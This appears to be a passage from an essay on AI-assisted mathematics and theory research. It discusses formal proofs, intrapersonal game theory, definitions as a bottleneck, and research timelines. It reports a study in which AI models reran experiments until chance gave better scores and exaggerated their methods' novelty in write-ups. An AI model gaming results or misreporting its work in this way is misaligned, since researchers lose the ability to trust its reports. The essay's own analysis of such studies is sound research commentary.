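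Mathematicians can spot the mistake about Fermat's theorem because they agree on what the theorem is supposed to say. More elaborate statements are harder to check. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement alone depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. A definition of a rational agent is harder still to check, because experts could understand every line and still disagree about whether it describes rationality.

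It also matters whether people can understand a result. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) accept that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but argue that a formal proof is valuable mainly for what people can do with it, including reworking its concepts for new purposes. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, came with a formal proof that leaves little doubt about its correctness, but they describe the written version as mostly incomprehensible. Such a proof can settle a well-posed question, but it would help less in agent foundations, where people need to understand an idea well enough to apply it to systems that differ from the theorem's idealised ones.

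*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a LessWrong post from October, is a small example of AI-assisted game theory. It treats a person's present and future selves as separate players, and AI did a substantial part of the mathematics. Suppose a task takes two days, each day's work costs 1, and finishing is worth 3. Working both days gains 1, and working only one day loses 1. If a person expects to rest tomorrow, she does best to rest today, and once she has rested today, she does best to rest tomorrow. Resting on both days is therefore a Nash equilibrium between her two selves, although they want the same thing. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* applies a version of Nash equilibrium to stable self-defeating patterns of this general kind.

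Subgame perfection would exclude the pattern in this example, because if she did work today, finishing tomorrow would gain her 3 and lose her only 1. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* describes players who distrust themselves anyway, using new equilibria defined by varying the one-shot deviation principle. Under the original principle, strategies in finite games where players see all earlier moves are subgame perfect exactly when nobody can gain by changing a single move and then returning to their plan. One long-term aim of the post is to explain when someone can credibly threaten to do something that would also hurt them, which is close to the question that led Selten to subgame perfection. AI assistance made the mathematics easier, but the post still treats what makes a player coherent as an open question and offers only a tentative answer.

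### Is choosing definitions the new bottleneck?

In its launch announcement, Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that AI models are much worse at this kind of judgement than the best human researchers. Some theorists working on similar problems had the same impression earlier in 2026. They found language models useful for locating known results, writing code and occasionally completing a technical but conceptually simple proof. The models were almost always useless for new ideas, although these theorists were still testing the latest models.

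Formal studies of AI research support this view only in part. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and both exaggerated in their write-ups how new their methods were.

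This fits the idea that judgement is scarce. But newer models in the same study that had probably memorised the human paper still did not fully match its results, so carrying out an idea was also a bottleneck, at least in experimental work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a different pattern for two unpublished papers. Agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected their answers to the research questions.

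Research judgement is also improving. Prime Intellect, an AI company, compared models on a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps. The best models were much better than the rest, including at choosing which experiments to run, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

None of these studies asked a model to choose a mathematical definition, so the claim about definitions remains plausible but largely untested. One could test it as Epoch did, by giving a model the problem behind a recent definition it had not seen and comparing its proposal with the published one. The judges would need to agree on what makes a definition good, which is manageable in a field with settled standards. Refinement theorists had no such agreement, and researchers in agent foundations don't either.

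### The case for unfinished theory

A defender of ambitious theory can accept all this and still think the work is worthwhile, because one rare conceptual success, such as the theory of computation, may be worth a great many failures. If full success in the earlier calculation is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the work is worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.7%, or about one success in 140 attempts. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows what success in agent foundations would be worth, and people can justify almost any project by assuming that success would be valuable enough.

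A theory that would take decades to finish may also come too late. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that later AI systems could finish it. Even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda gives people something specific to ask those systems to work on, so they don't have to rely as much on the systems' own judgement. He thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which have few short-term uses.

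Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing both the probability of each scenario and the difference one could make in it. The original numbers can show how much Nesov's argument matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives too soon for humans to finish the theory, and that the alternative research is worth 12 either way. The chance of full success needed to justify the work then depends on how much of its value survives in the fast scenario:

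| Value that survives if powerful AI arrives soon | Chance of full success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One tenth | 17.7% |
| Half | 11.6% |
| All | 7.4% |

Charbel-Raphaël, commenting on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, estimated that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. If he is right, Nesov's argument lowers the threshold only from 20% to 17.7%. If powerful AI were certain to arrive soon, even guaranteed success would be worth only 10, less than the alternative. Charbel-Raphaël also warned that a mistaken agenda could entrench bad ideas, and that researchers have an obvious motive to believe their unfinished work will matter.

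Another commenter pointed out that AI systems will complete a theory only if someone directs them to work on it, which may require the support of the companies that own them. Others replied that researchers could use publicly available models, unless companies stopped releasing their best ones. That worry has become more serious now that OpenAI has published its 722 manuscripts without releasing the model that wrote them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*. Resolution cites access to such models as one reason for building a large organisation with good security.

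The form of an unfinished theory also affects how much of it survives. Kohlberg and Mertens left a list of requirements, and others could later prove what followed from similar requirements. If researchers instead give an AI system several rival definitions with no agreed test, it will have to choose between them, and people will have to trust its choice without a proof to check. In Epoch's study, the models gave misleading accounts even of results that researchers could verify.
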